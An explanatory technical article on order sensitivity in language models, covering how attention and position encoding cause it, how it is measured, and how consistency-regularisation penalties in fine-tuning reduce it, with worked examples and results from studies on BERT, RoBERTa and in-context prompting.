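# Consistency regularisation against order sensitivity in fine-tuned language models

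## What order sensitivity is and how it is measured

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow a given input, called the prompt. A prompt often contains a list, such as the answer options of a test question or passages from a search engine, and the model's answer can depend on the order of that list. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains the character sequence East. The model answered correctly, but it got the same question wrong when two of the suits were swapped to give (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

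Order sensitivity is a change in a model's output that comes only from rearranging input items whose order should not affect the answer. Each arrangement is a permutation. Three answer options have six permutations, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

One way to reduce order sensitivity is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In consistency regularisation, developers give the model the same input in several orders during fine-tuning and add a penalty that grows the more its outputs differ. Because the penalty favours the same output for every order, it can do harm if the order carries information or if the model settles on a wrong answer.

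Mistakes like the one about East are rare on such an easy task. Llama-3.3-70B answered 99.5% of 8.7 million such queries correctly. But Hergert and colleagues also measured the share of questions on which a model did not give the same answer for every ordering of the set. That share was much higher than the error rate, because a wrong answer on just one of the 24 orderings is enough for a question to be counted.

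### Why an item's place changes the computation

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a layer give a different result when a document moves to another place in the prompt. The feed-forward networks, projections and normalisation steps do not, because they process each token's vector separately. Position affects the result only through attention, the step in which information passes between tokens, and it does so in two ways.

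To update token $i$, attention compares a "query" vector $q_i$, computed from that token, with a "key" vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ it can attend to. It converts the scores $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, into weights that sum to one, then uses them to average the tokens' contents. This calculation by itself ignores token order, so developers add position information. In rotary position encoding, the most popular scheme, the network rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The score between two tokens then also depends on the distance between them. Moving a passage from first to last in a list therefore changes its distance from the text after the list, which changes the weight it receives.

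The causal mask is the other way in. Text generators learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so their developers block attention to anything later: token $i$ draws only on tokens $j \le i$. Take a question followed by three passages, A, B and C. In the order A, B, C, the tokens of passage A draw on the question and on A itself. In the order B, C, A, they draw on B and C as well. The vectors for A now differ although no word of it has changed, and the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer, averages over different material. (Some models lift the mask within the prompt, so that every item can draw on every other.)

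Either mechanism alone can give a model information about token order. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models without any position encoding performed competitively with standard ones, and that their internal vectors still contained the absolute position of each token. They conjecture that the mask provides this information by letting the network infer how many tokens come before a given one. Removing both mechanisms would end order sensitivity, but the resulting model would be unacceptable. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that it would be a "bag of words" model, for which "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input.

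The two mechanisms also favour different tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified network with only masked attention, the first token's share of influence on every later token approaches 100% as layers are added. This happens because early tokens contribute both directly and through later tokens that already contain information from them. Relative position encodings, such as rotary encodings, instead favour nearby tokens. Real models do not become this dependent on the first token, which *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) attributes to residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward past the attention step. Including these connections in the calculation often produces a U-shaped prediction, with strong influence at both ends of the prompt and weak influence in the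 middle, and reduces the mismatch with the influence measured in real models by about 85%.

Different internal vectors can lead to the same answer, and usually do. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that an answer flips when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and their positions determine which one it picks. They took the questions on which reordering changed the answers of GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT, and asked the models whether more than one option could be highly probable. The models answered yes in over 94% of cases. This evidence is indirect, because the models' actual probabilities were not available, but it fits the mechanism, in which a small positional bias matters most when the model has little other basis for choosing between options. Fine-tuning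 data that favour one position can increase that bias.

### Which rearrangements keep the meaning

The definition depends on which reorderings should not affect the answer. Answer options can usually be reordered safely, as can product reviews or passages that each stand on their own. Reordering the words of a sentence or the steps of a procedure can change the meaning. For example, "switch off the current, then open the case" is good advice only in that order. A search engine's ranking is harder to classify, because the passages mean the same in any order but their rank is some evidence of which one is most useful.

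Some questions depend on the order of their answer options or images, so a model that changes its answer when these are shuffled may be right to do so. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found 78 such questions among those they took from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. These had options such as "all of the above", which refer to the other options and read oddly at the top of a list. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) shuffled sets of images and had to discard 52 of the 70 items in one test because the question or its options referred to images by position.

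A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring an order that matters. Earlier studies found that BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune to classify text, often kept its answer with high confidence after researchers scrambled the words. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) reports that a standard BERT model judged 185 of 967 sentences grammatical after their words had been shuffled in chunks of three.

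Their remedy, Forced Invalidation, copies training examples, shuffles the copies in chunks of one, two or three words, and gives them a new label, "invalid". The model then trains on equal numbers of intact and shuffled examples. In a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model labelled 94.5% of examples invalid when the first sentence was shuffled in three-word chunks, and 99.2% when it was shuffled word by word. It also labelled 1.4% of intact examples invalid.

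The method failed on one test, which asks for the most likely ending to a short scene. Shuffling the opening sentence still made little difference to the model. Al-Negheimish and colleagues traced this to the test, because a model can pick the right ending 60% of the time without the opening sentence. Since the model hardly needs that sentence, its word order provides little training signal.

Forced Invalidation trains a model to respond differently to an input and its shuffled copy, whereas a consistency penalty trains it to respond the same way to both. Neither method determines whether a given rearrangement should change the response, so whoever builds the training set has to decide.

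### Four measures

Suppose a model answers four questions, each with its options in four orders. The table below uses invented data and lists each chosen option by its content, not its letter, because the right answer's letter changes with the order.

| Question | Correct answer | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
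| Largest planet | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | Saturn | Jupiter |
| Metal that is liquid at 20 °C | mercury | gallium | tin | mercury | gallium |
| Longest river in Europe | Volga | Danube | Danube | Danube | Danube |

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) formally define the first two measures in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. Suppose there are $N$ questions and a set $\Pi$ of orders. Let $\hat a_n(\pi)$ be the model's answer to question $n$ under order $\pi$, and let $g_n$ be the correct answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

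**Average accuracy** is the share of correct answers over all questions and orders:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_n(\pi)=g_n]$$

The model gives 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8 correct answers out of 16, or 50%.

**Worst-order accuracy** is the share of questions that the model gets right under every order:

$$A_{\min} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_n(\pi)=g_n \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi]$$

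Only the question about Australia qualifies, so the figure is 25%. The measure uses the worst order for each question separately, so it can be lower than the accuracy in every column.

**Agreement rate** is the share of orders on which the model gives its most common answer to a question, averaged over questions. Papers often call it consistency. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) computes it over all 24 orders of four options. The four questions here score 4/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 4/4, which average to 81.25%.

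**The consistently-wrong rate** is the share of questions on which the model gives the same incorrect answer under every order (some authors require this only for most orders). Only the river question meets this definition, so the rate is 25%.

Average accuracy alone does not reveal the order sensitivity in this table. Every column scores 50%, yet the answer changes at least once on half the questions, a share that many studies report as the flip rate. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. A model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions varied by only 0.8 percentage points across four rotations of the options, but just 62.6% of the questions kept the same answer throughout.

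Agreement has the opposite weakness, because the river question gets a perfect score even though the model's answer is wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial exam questions with ten kinds of variation, one of which was reordering the options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came from cases where agreement was almost perfect. Where only the option order varied, every one of these high-agreement errors was the same wrong answer each time. Agreement is still somewhat informative, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher where it was low. A training method can nonetheless raise agreement by turning inconsistent answers, as in the mercury row, into consistently wrong ones, as in the Volga row.

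Stability can also improve without a gain in accuracy. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions in free text, then matched each answer to an option in a second step. The flip rate fell by 7.6 points from 20.3%, with no significant change in accuracy. When they replaced the matching step with a mechanical text comparison, the flip rate was zero by construction, but accuracy dropped sharply.

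All these figures depend on how many orders a researcher tries. Testing every order quickly becomes impossible as the number of options grows, so many studies use rotations, which put each option in each position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared the four rotations of four options with all 24 orders, and found that the rotations reveal 76.9% of the questions whose correctness changes with order. Worst-order accuracy cannot rise as more orders are tried. Liu and colleagues report that the worst-order accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that picks one item from a list of options, is 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, because they try as many orders as there are options, so a question with more options has more chances to be answered wrongly.

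The same caution applies to *TCM-5CEval*, a test of knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models each single-choice question in all five rotations of its options, and awarded credit only if all five answers were right. Every model scored lower than it did with a single order, which the rule almost guarantees, so the size of the drop is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 92.0% to 84.4% on core knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 78.7% to 47.0% on acupuncture and other treatments without drugs.

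Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order. Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and assumed the outputs were deterministic. But when Paruchuri and colleagues repeatedly sent identical prompts to two Gemini models at temperature zero, some answers changed. After they subtracted this background variation, order accounted for roughly 51–75% of the answer changes on one set of multiple-choice questions.

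### From 2021 to current models

Order sensitivity became a prominent problem with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a handful of worked examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with four labelled film reviews in all 24 orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. Good orders did not carry over between models. One that scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the next size down. Scale helped more on some tasks than on others. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on film reviews, but still 7.3 points on separating subjective from objective sentences.

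Five years later, much stronger models still show the effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen of these models sets of 2,000 short items, split 1,100 to 900 between two classes, and asked which class was in the majority. They used only items that two of the models had classified correctly when shown them one at a time, and presented each set in seven orders. Two models rarely finished within the output limit. For the other thirteen, the accuracy gap between the best and worst orders ranged from 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91 for Gemma 4 26B. Accuracy was generally highest when the majority items came first.

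Ordinary shuffling would produce smaller gaps, since most of these arrangements deliberately group or interleave the two classes. Each arrangement also had only ten runs per sample of items. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, and it remained visible with 100 items. The models' written reasoning suggests one cause besides the mask and the position encoding. Of 222 reasoning records that ended in a wrong answer, 72% mentioned mainly items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200.

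Chen and colleagues tried three alternative prompts on three models. One prompt stressed that every item counts, another suggested tallying the items in groups, and the third had the model write its own instructions first. None consistently improved accuracy, and large gaps between arrangements remained with all three.

Paruchuri and colleagues reached a similar result with 18 models that accept both text and images, tested in May 2026. They tried six orders per item and counted a flip if the answer changed at all. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on 13.4% of items, and the average across models was 35%. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flip rate on difficult medical questions from 30% to 18%. The same instruction left its flip rate on visual mathematics problems at 29%, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash's rate on the medical questions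 rose from 26% to 30%. Paruchuri and colleagues concluded that changes to training or architecture were more promising, though they tested neither.

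## Sentence pairs: how a consistency penalty works

The simplest input for a consistency penalty is a pair of items, which has only two orders. In paraphrase detection, a model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its answer can change when the sentences are swapped, even though the correct answer stays the same. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, fine-tuned BERT on this task and gave it the questions "Is consciousness possible without self-awareness?" and "Is self-awareness possible without consciousness?" BERT labelled them paraphrases in that order but correctly labelled them different when they were swapped.

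### The training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the label loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. To add a consistency penalty, developers run the model on each pair twice, once in each order. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the possible labels in one order, $q$ its probabilities in the other, and $y$ the correct label. The objective is then

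$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big] + \lambda\, D(p, q)$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts relative to correctness. With more than two versions of an input, developers can average the divergence over all pairs. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) does this with altered copies of images.

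Kumar and Joshi tried two divergences. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

It equals the extra label loss, on average, from predicting $q$ when the labels really follow $p$. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares each distribution with their midpoint, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

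$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

This version is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

The correct label $y$ appears only in the label loss. Developers can therefore apply the penalty to unlabelled pairs, but the penalty does not depend on whether a shared answer is right or wrong.

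### A worked example

Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other. Both answers are right, but the model is much less confident in one of them. The midpoint gives the correct label 0.75, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.75} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.072$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} = 0.054$$

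The JS divergence is the average of the two, 0.063 nats. The table compares this case with three in which the two orders agree.

| Probability of the correct label in each order | Mean label loss | JS divergence | Penalty at λ = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.288 | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.609 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 |

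Moving both probabilities to 0.75 removes the penalty and slightly lowers the label loss. Moving both to 0.2 also removes the penalty, but it raises the label loss because the model is now wrong in both orders.

The size of $\lambda$ determines how the model reaches agreement. At the starting point, the label loss pushes the 0.9 upwards with a slope of 0.56, while the JS term pushes it downwards with a slope of 0.55 times $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ these forces nearly cancel, so the 0.9 stays roughly where it is while the 0.6 rises. At $\lambda = 10$ the penalty dominates, and the better prediction gets worse as the two approach each other. (In a real network the two predictions share all their weights, so they do not move this independently.)

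A very large $\lambda$ can make the total lower for a pair of wrong answers than for a pair of right ones. When $\lambda$ is above about 21, being consistently wrong, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2, gives a lower total than being right with uneven confidence, at 0.9 and 0.6. Being right with even confidence still gives the lowest total. The danger is greatest early in training, before the model has learned which label is right.

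### What the penalty did to BERT and RoBERTa

Kumar and Joshi addressed this danger by raising $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 100, so that the model could classify pairs reasonably well before the penalty became strong. (They add the two label losses instead of averaging them, so their 100 corresponds to 50 in the formula above.) With $\lambda$ fixed, training took about 15 passes through the data instead of at most three. *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for similar caution. It argues that a consistency term can change the weight that training gives to important features, which can worsen performance on new data, particularly in the early stages.

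Kumar and Joshi trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on a pool of about 327,000 question pairs from Quora, 49,000 pairs from PAWS (a dataset built partly by swapping words within sentences), and 3,300 pairs of news sentences. They repeated each run with four random seeds. The comparison models also trained on every pair in both orders, so any difference comes from the penalty, not from extra data.

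The table shows accuracy and the share of test pairs that kept the same label when their sentences were swapped, which is 100% minus the flip rate.

| Model and test set | Same label, no penalty | Same label, JS | Same label, KL | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, JS | Accuracy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Quora | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| BERT, PAWS | 96.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
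| BERT, news | 91.1% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 78.3% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 97.0% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| RoBERTa, PAWS | 96.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| RoBERTa, news | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 82.4% | 79.2% | 74.7% |

The penalty removed about half to four-fifths of the flips. It also brought the model's confidence in the two orders closer together. For BERT on Quora pairs, the typical (root-mean-square) gap fell from about 7.7 percentage points to 2.2 with JS and 1.1 with KL.

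Accuracy did not improve along with consistency. With JS it barely changed on Quora and PAWS, and it fell by 1.7 and 3.2 points on the news pairs. With KL it fell in every case, by between 1.1 and 7.7 points. Kumar and Joshi report that none of these losses is statistically significant. That is plausible for BERT with JS on the news pairs, where 1.7 points is about six of the 366 test items. It is harder to accept for BERT with KL on Quora, where a loss of 2.4 points means about 870 more errors among 36,384 pairs.

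Some of the added agreement in these figures was on the wrong label. With only two labels, if the model gets a pair wrong in one order and its answer does not flip, it is wrong in both orders. For BERT on the news pairs, the share of consistently wrong answers was therefore at most 21.7% without a penalty and at least 24.7% with KL.

Kumar and Joshi were surprised that KL produced slightly more agreement than JS, and left the question open. The likely explanation is that KL divergence is larger, at about four times the JS divergence for two similar distributions. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 0.226 or 0.311, depending on direction, while the JS divergence is 0.063. Using the same values of $\lambda$ for both therefore makes the KL penalty several times stronger, which would also explain why it reduced accuracy more. The results are weak evidence of which divergence is better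 at equal strength.

Kumar and Joshi also fine-tuned the trained models on other tasks. Accuracy on single-sentence sentiment classification did not fall. But some tasks involve pairs whose order matters. For example, "a dog is running" implies "an animal is running", but the reverse does not hold. On one such task, judging whether a passage answers a question, BERT scored 87.9% without the penalty in its earlier training, 74.5% with the JS penalty and 71.2% with the KL penalty. RoBERTa lost only 3 to 5 points. Kumar and Joshi advise against using the penalty before training on such tasks.

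### Why ignoring order need not raise the loss

Consistency does not inevitably cause the accuracy losses on paraphrases. When sentence order is irrelevant, any order-sensitive model has an order-insensitive counterpart whose expected label loss is no higher.

To build it, run the model on all $K$ orders of an input and average the probabilities. The result is the same whichever order the input arrived in. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never lies below the curve. Jensen's inequality then gives

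$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_k(y)$$

The left side of the inequality is the averaged predictor's loss, and the right side is the original model's expected loss when all orders are equally likely and share the same correct answer. In the worked example, the two sides are 0.288 and 0.308. The inequality holds for every input, so it also holds for the expected loss over all inputs.

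Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, proved that averaging a model's outputs over transformations of its input does not raise the expected loss. The result holds for any convex loss and for a broad class of transformations, including rotations of an image and permutations of a set, as long as transforming the inputs leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged. If some orders are more common because they carry information about the answer, this condition fails and averaging can raise the loss. A lemma in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) shows that averaging keeps the mean output and removes the part of its variance that comes from the transformations.

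The guarantee covers only loss, so accuracy can still fall. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in one order and 0.1 in the other. It is right half the time, with a mean loss of 1.41. Predicting the average, 0.35, in both orders lowers the loss to 1.05 but makes the answer wrong each time.

The inequality also doesn't guarantee that training with a penalty will find a good order-insensitive model. Developers could skip the penalty and average the model's outputs over orders each time they use it, which requires running it once per order. Kumar and Joshi object that averaging only masks the model's mistakes.

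Averaging the predictions during training has a different weakness, because only the average has to be right and a confident correct prediction for one version of an input can make up for poor predictions for several others. Botev and colleagues compared the two approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using eight altered copies of each image. Averaging the label losses gave 79.3% accuracy, and averaging the probabilities gave 76.6%. Adding a KL penalty between the copies' predictions raised these to 80.1% and 80.4%, which suggests that averaging the probabilities had done worse because the individual predictions did not agree enough.

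### Limited data and missing labels

The difference between 0.308 and 0.288 in the worked example is also the part of the ordinary label loss that comes from disagreement between the orders. Shuffled augmentation, which trains on several orders of each example with the same correct answer, therefore discourages disagreement to some extent even without an explicit penalty.

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1 in every order, all its distributions are identical, so the label loss and the divergence are both zero and the penalty has no effect. A large network that has memorised its training labels in this way may still be order-sensitive on new inputs, but a penalty computed on the training examples does not measure that sensitivity. The penalty can have more effect when the model cannot fit every label in every order, when the data cover only a few of the possible orders,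 or when some inputs have no labels.

The method became popular for training on data with missing labels. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, trace the idea to a 2014 paper by Bachman, Alsharif and Precup. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced an influential version for text in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*. They computed the label loss on a few labelled examples and the penalty on a much larger unlabelled set. The penalty compared the model's prediction for each text with its prediction for a paraphrase, made by translating the text into French and back. The original text served as the teacher, meaning that training treated its prediction as fixed and adjusted the prediction for the paraphrase to match.

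When a large BERT model was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative from only 20 labelled examples, the penalty cut its error rate from 11.7% to 4.8%. The same model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews had an error rate of 4.5%.

Xie and colleagues explain such gains with a graph. Each possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if the alteration can turn one into the other. If the model must give the same answer at both ends of every line, one labelled example determines the answer for every input connected to it, directly or through other inputs. The number of labels needed then depends on the number of separate clusters in the graph. They assume that no alteration changes the correct label and that every alteration is reversible.

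Swapping two sentences satisfies both assumptions, but each cluster in the resulting graph contains only two points, the pair and its reversal. A label for one pair therefore does not help determine the label of any other pair. By this argument, a penalty on unlabelled swapped pairs should improve consistency much more than accuracy.

An earlier experiment fits that prediction. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). If one sentence contradicts another, the reverse also holds, but implication can run in only one direction, so they penalised only differences between the two orders in the probability of contradiction. Their penalty is $|\log c(P,H) - \log c(H,P)|$, where $c(P,H)$ is that probability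 for sentences $P$ and $H$ in that order. The model can still give different answers about implication in the two orders without being penalised.

When ordinary BERT predicted a contradiction in at least one order, about 60% of the time it did not predict one in the other order. Training with the penalty on swapped copies and on 100,000 unlabelled pairs greatly reduced this inconsistency. Models trained with the penalty on 1% of the labels were much more consistent than models trained without it on all the labels. Accuracy hardly changed. With all the labels, it rose from 90.3% to 90.5% on one test and from 84.0% to 84.3% on another.

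Li and colleagues also observed that, with no labels to tie predictions to the truth, their consistency terms can push every prediction towards "neutral", which satisfies the rules perfectly but makes the model useless. A milder shift appeared even with full labels. In a version that also included a rule about groups of three sentences, the number of unlabelled test pairs that BERT called neutral in both orders rose from about 39,000 to 73,000 out of 100,000. Many of these predictions may be correct, since the pairs were random sentences on the same topic. But nobody had labelled the pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether BERT's judgement improved or it just defaulted to neutral more often.

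Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) later applied the penalty across languages in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*. They trained a multilingual model on English examples and penalised it when its predictions changed for altered versions, such as sentences with some words replaced by foreign translations. They used KL in both directions, treating each version in turn as a fixed teacher for the other. This type of penalty alone raised accuracy on a multilingual paraphrase test from 84.9% to 87.2%.

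They also compared the penalty with ordinary training on the same kinds of altered text. With word replacement, ordinary training raised accuracy on natural language inference from 74.9% to 76.5%, and the penalty raised it to 77.6%. On a question-answering test, ordinary training lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.8, while the penalty raised it to 67.6. The penalty improved accuracy as well as consistency, probably because the altered texts, unlike reordered ones, connect English examples to languages for which the model had no labels.

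### A penalty compared with plain augmentation

Yang and colleagues asked whether a penalty uses altered copies more efficiently than training on them with labels. Their clearest result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. There are $N$ training examples with $d$ features, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $d_{\text{aug}}$ be the number of independent directions in which the altered copies differ from the originals. The expected error beyond that of the best possible model is

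$$\text{penalty: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{augmentation: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the alterations. The penalty forces the model to ignore every direction in which the copies vary, so it has fewer quantities to estimate from noisy labels. In one of their simulations, with 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and 25 altered directions, the formula gives an error of 0.1 for the penalty. For augmentation it allows anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

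The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the alterations never change the expected label. It also assumes that the altered data determine a unique solution and that the penalty is infinitely strong, so the model must treat each copy exactly like its original. The error is averaged over the training inputs and their copies, not over new inputs.

Even under these assumptions, the advantage disappears for swapped sentences. Consider a linear model with one set of weights for the first sentence's features and another for the second's. If every training pair appears in both orders with the same label, exchanging the two sets of weights leaves the total loss unchanged. The loss has a single minimum, so the two sets must be equal there. Plain augmentation therefore produces a perfectly order-insensitive model, and $d'$ is zero. Lyle and colleagues proved a more general version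 for linear models trained on all transformations of their data. With ten passages, no training set can include every order, so this argument does not apply.

Even complete augmentation may not make neural networks, which are not linear, fully insensitive to order. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), augmentation generally makes networks only approximately insensitive to a transformation. On inputs unlike the training data, their outputs can vary more across transformed versions as training continues. Kumar and Joshi's comparison models remained sensitive to order after training on both orders of every pair, changing their label on 3% to 9% of test pairs when the order was reversed.

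Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with seven altered copies of each. Training on labelled copies gave 69.4% accuracy. The alternative used labels only for the originals and a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, to connect them to the copies. Its accuracy was 70.6% at $\lambda = 5$, but 68.6% at $\lambda = 1$ and 68.7% at $\lambda = 20$, both worse than training on labelled copies. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), accuracy was 62.8%. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty's advantage over training on labelled copies was 2.1 points with one copy per image and 1.0 with fifteen, which fits the idea that it helps most when altered data are scarce.

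This comparison differs from that of Kumar and Joshi, who applied the labels to both orders and also added the penalty. Botev and colleagues' image experiments are closer to Kumar and Joshi's design, and adding the penalty to labelled copies in those experiments improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

Both approaches depend on alterations that preserve the label. Yang and colleagues extended their theory to alterations that change the label somewhat, and the penalty kept its advantage if $\lambda$ was well chosen. Augmentation gives the altered input the old label, whereas a moderate penalty only limits how far the two predictions differ. A fixed weight can still be too strong. When the researchers applied ten random transformations in a row, which made some images hard to recognise, the penalty at $\lambda = 10$ scored 69.0% and plain augmentation scored 69.7%. They attribute the reversal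 to the penalty enforcing agreement between images that no longer shared a label.

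## Examples in the prompt: aligning internal representations across orders

Training can cover both orders of a sentence pair, but only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of ten worked examples in a prompt. Prompts with worked examples rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a prompt might contain ten film reviews with their ratings, followed by an unrated review (the query) for the model to rate.

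The order of the examples can matter almost as much as the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.25 points across different sets. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. Trying up to 128 orders on labelled data usually found a good one, but the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. Developers would therefore have to repeat the search for each task, unless they could train the model to ignore the order.

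*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed InfoAC, a training method to reduce sensitivity to the order of examples in the prompt. Its penalty applies to the model's internal vectors, not to its output probabilities. InfoAC was tested on Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna, openly available models from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

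### Causal and prefix models

InfoAC grew out of a comparison between causal models, which keep the causal mask throughout, and prefix models, which lift it within the prompt.

Xiang and colleagues gave seven models film reviews from SST-5, a dataset with five ratings from very negative to very positive. Each prompt contained ten examples, which the researchers arranged in 20 random orders. They took a model's most common answer across these orders as its majority vote. Among the reviews with a correct vote, they measured the share for which at least one order gave a wrong answer. They call this the partial correct ratio, and lower is better.

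The table shows four of the models. Its last column, calculated from the other two, is the worst-order accuracy over the 20 orders.

| Model | Type | Majority-vote accuracy | Partial correct ratio | Right under all 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | prefix | 36.4% | 6.7% | 34% |
| Flan-UL2 | prefix | 55.0% | 10.1% | 49% |
| Llama-13B | causal | 48.3% | 58.4% | 20% |
| Vicuna-13B | causal | 50.2% | 54.1% | 23% |

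The ratio was 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL and 58.4% for Llama-13B, but Flan-T5-XXL was also the least accurate of the seven models. Flan-UL2 is better evidence because it was the most accurate and still had a low ratio. The gap was smaller on MMLU, where the ratio was about 10–11% for the prefix models and 18–25% for the causal ones.

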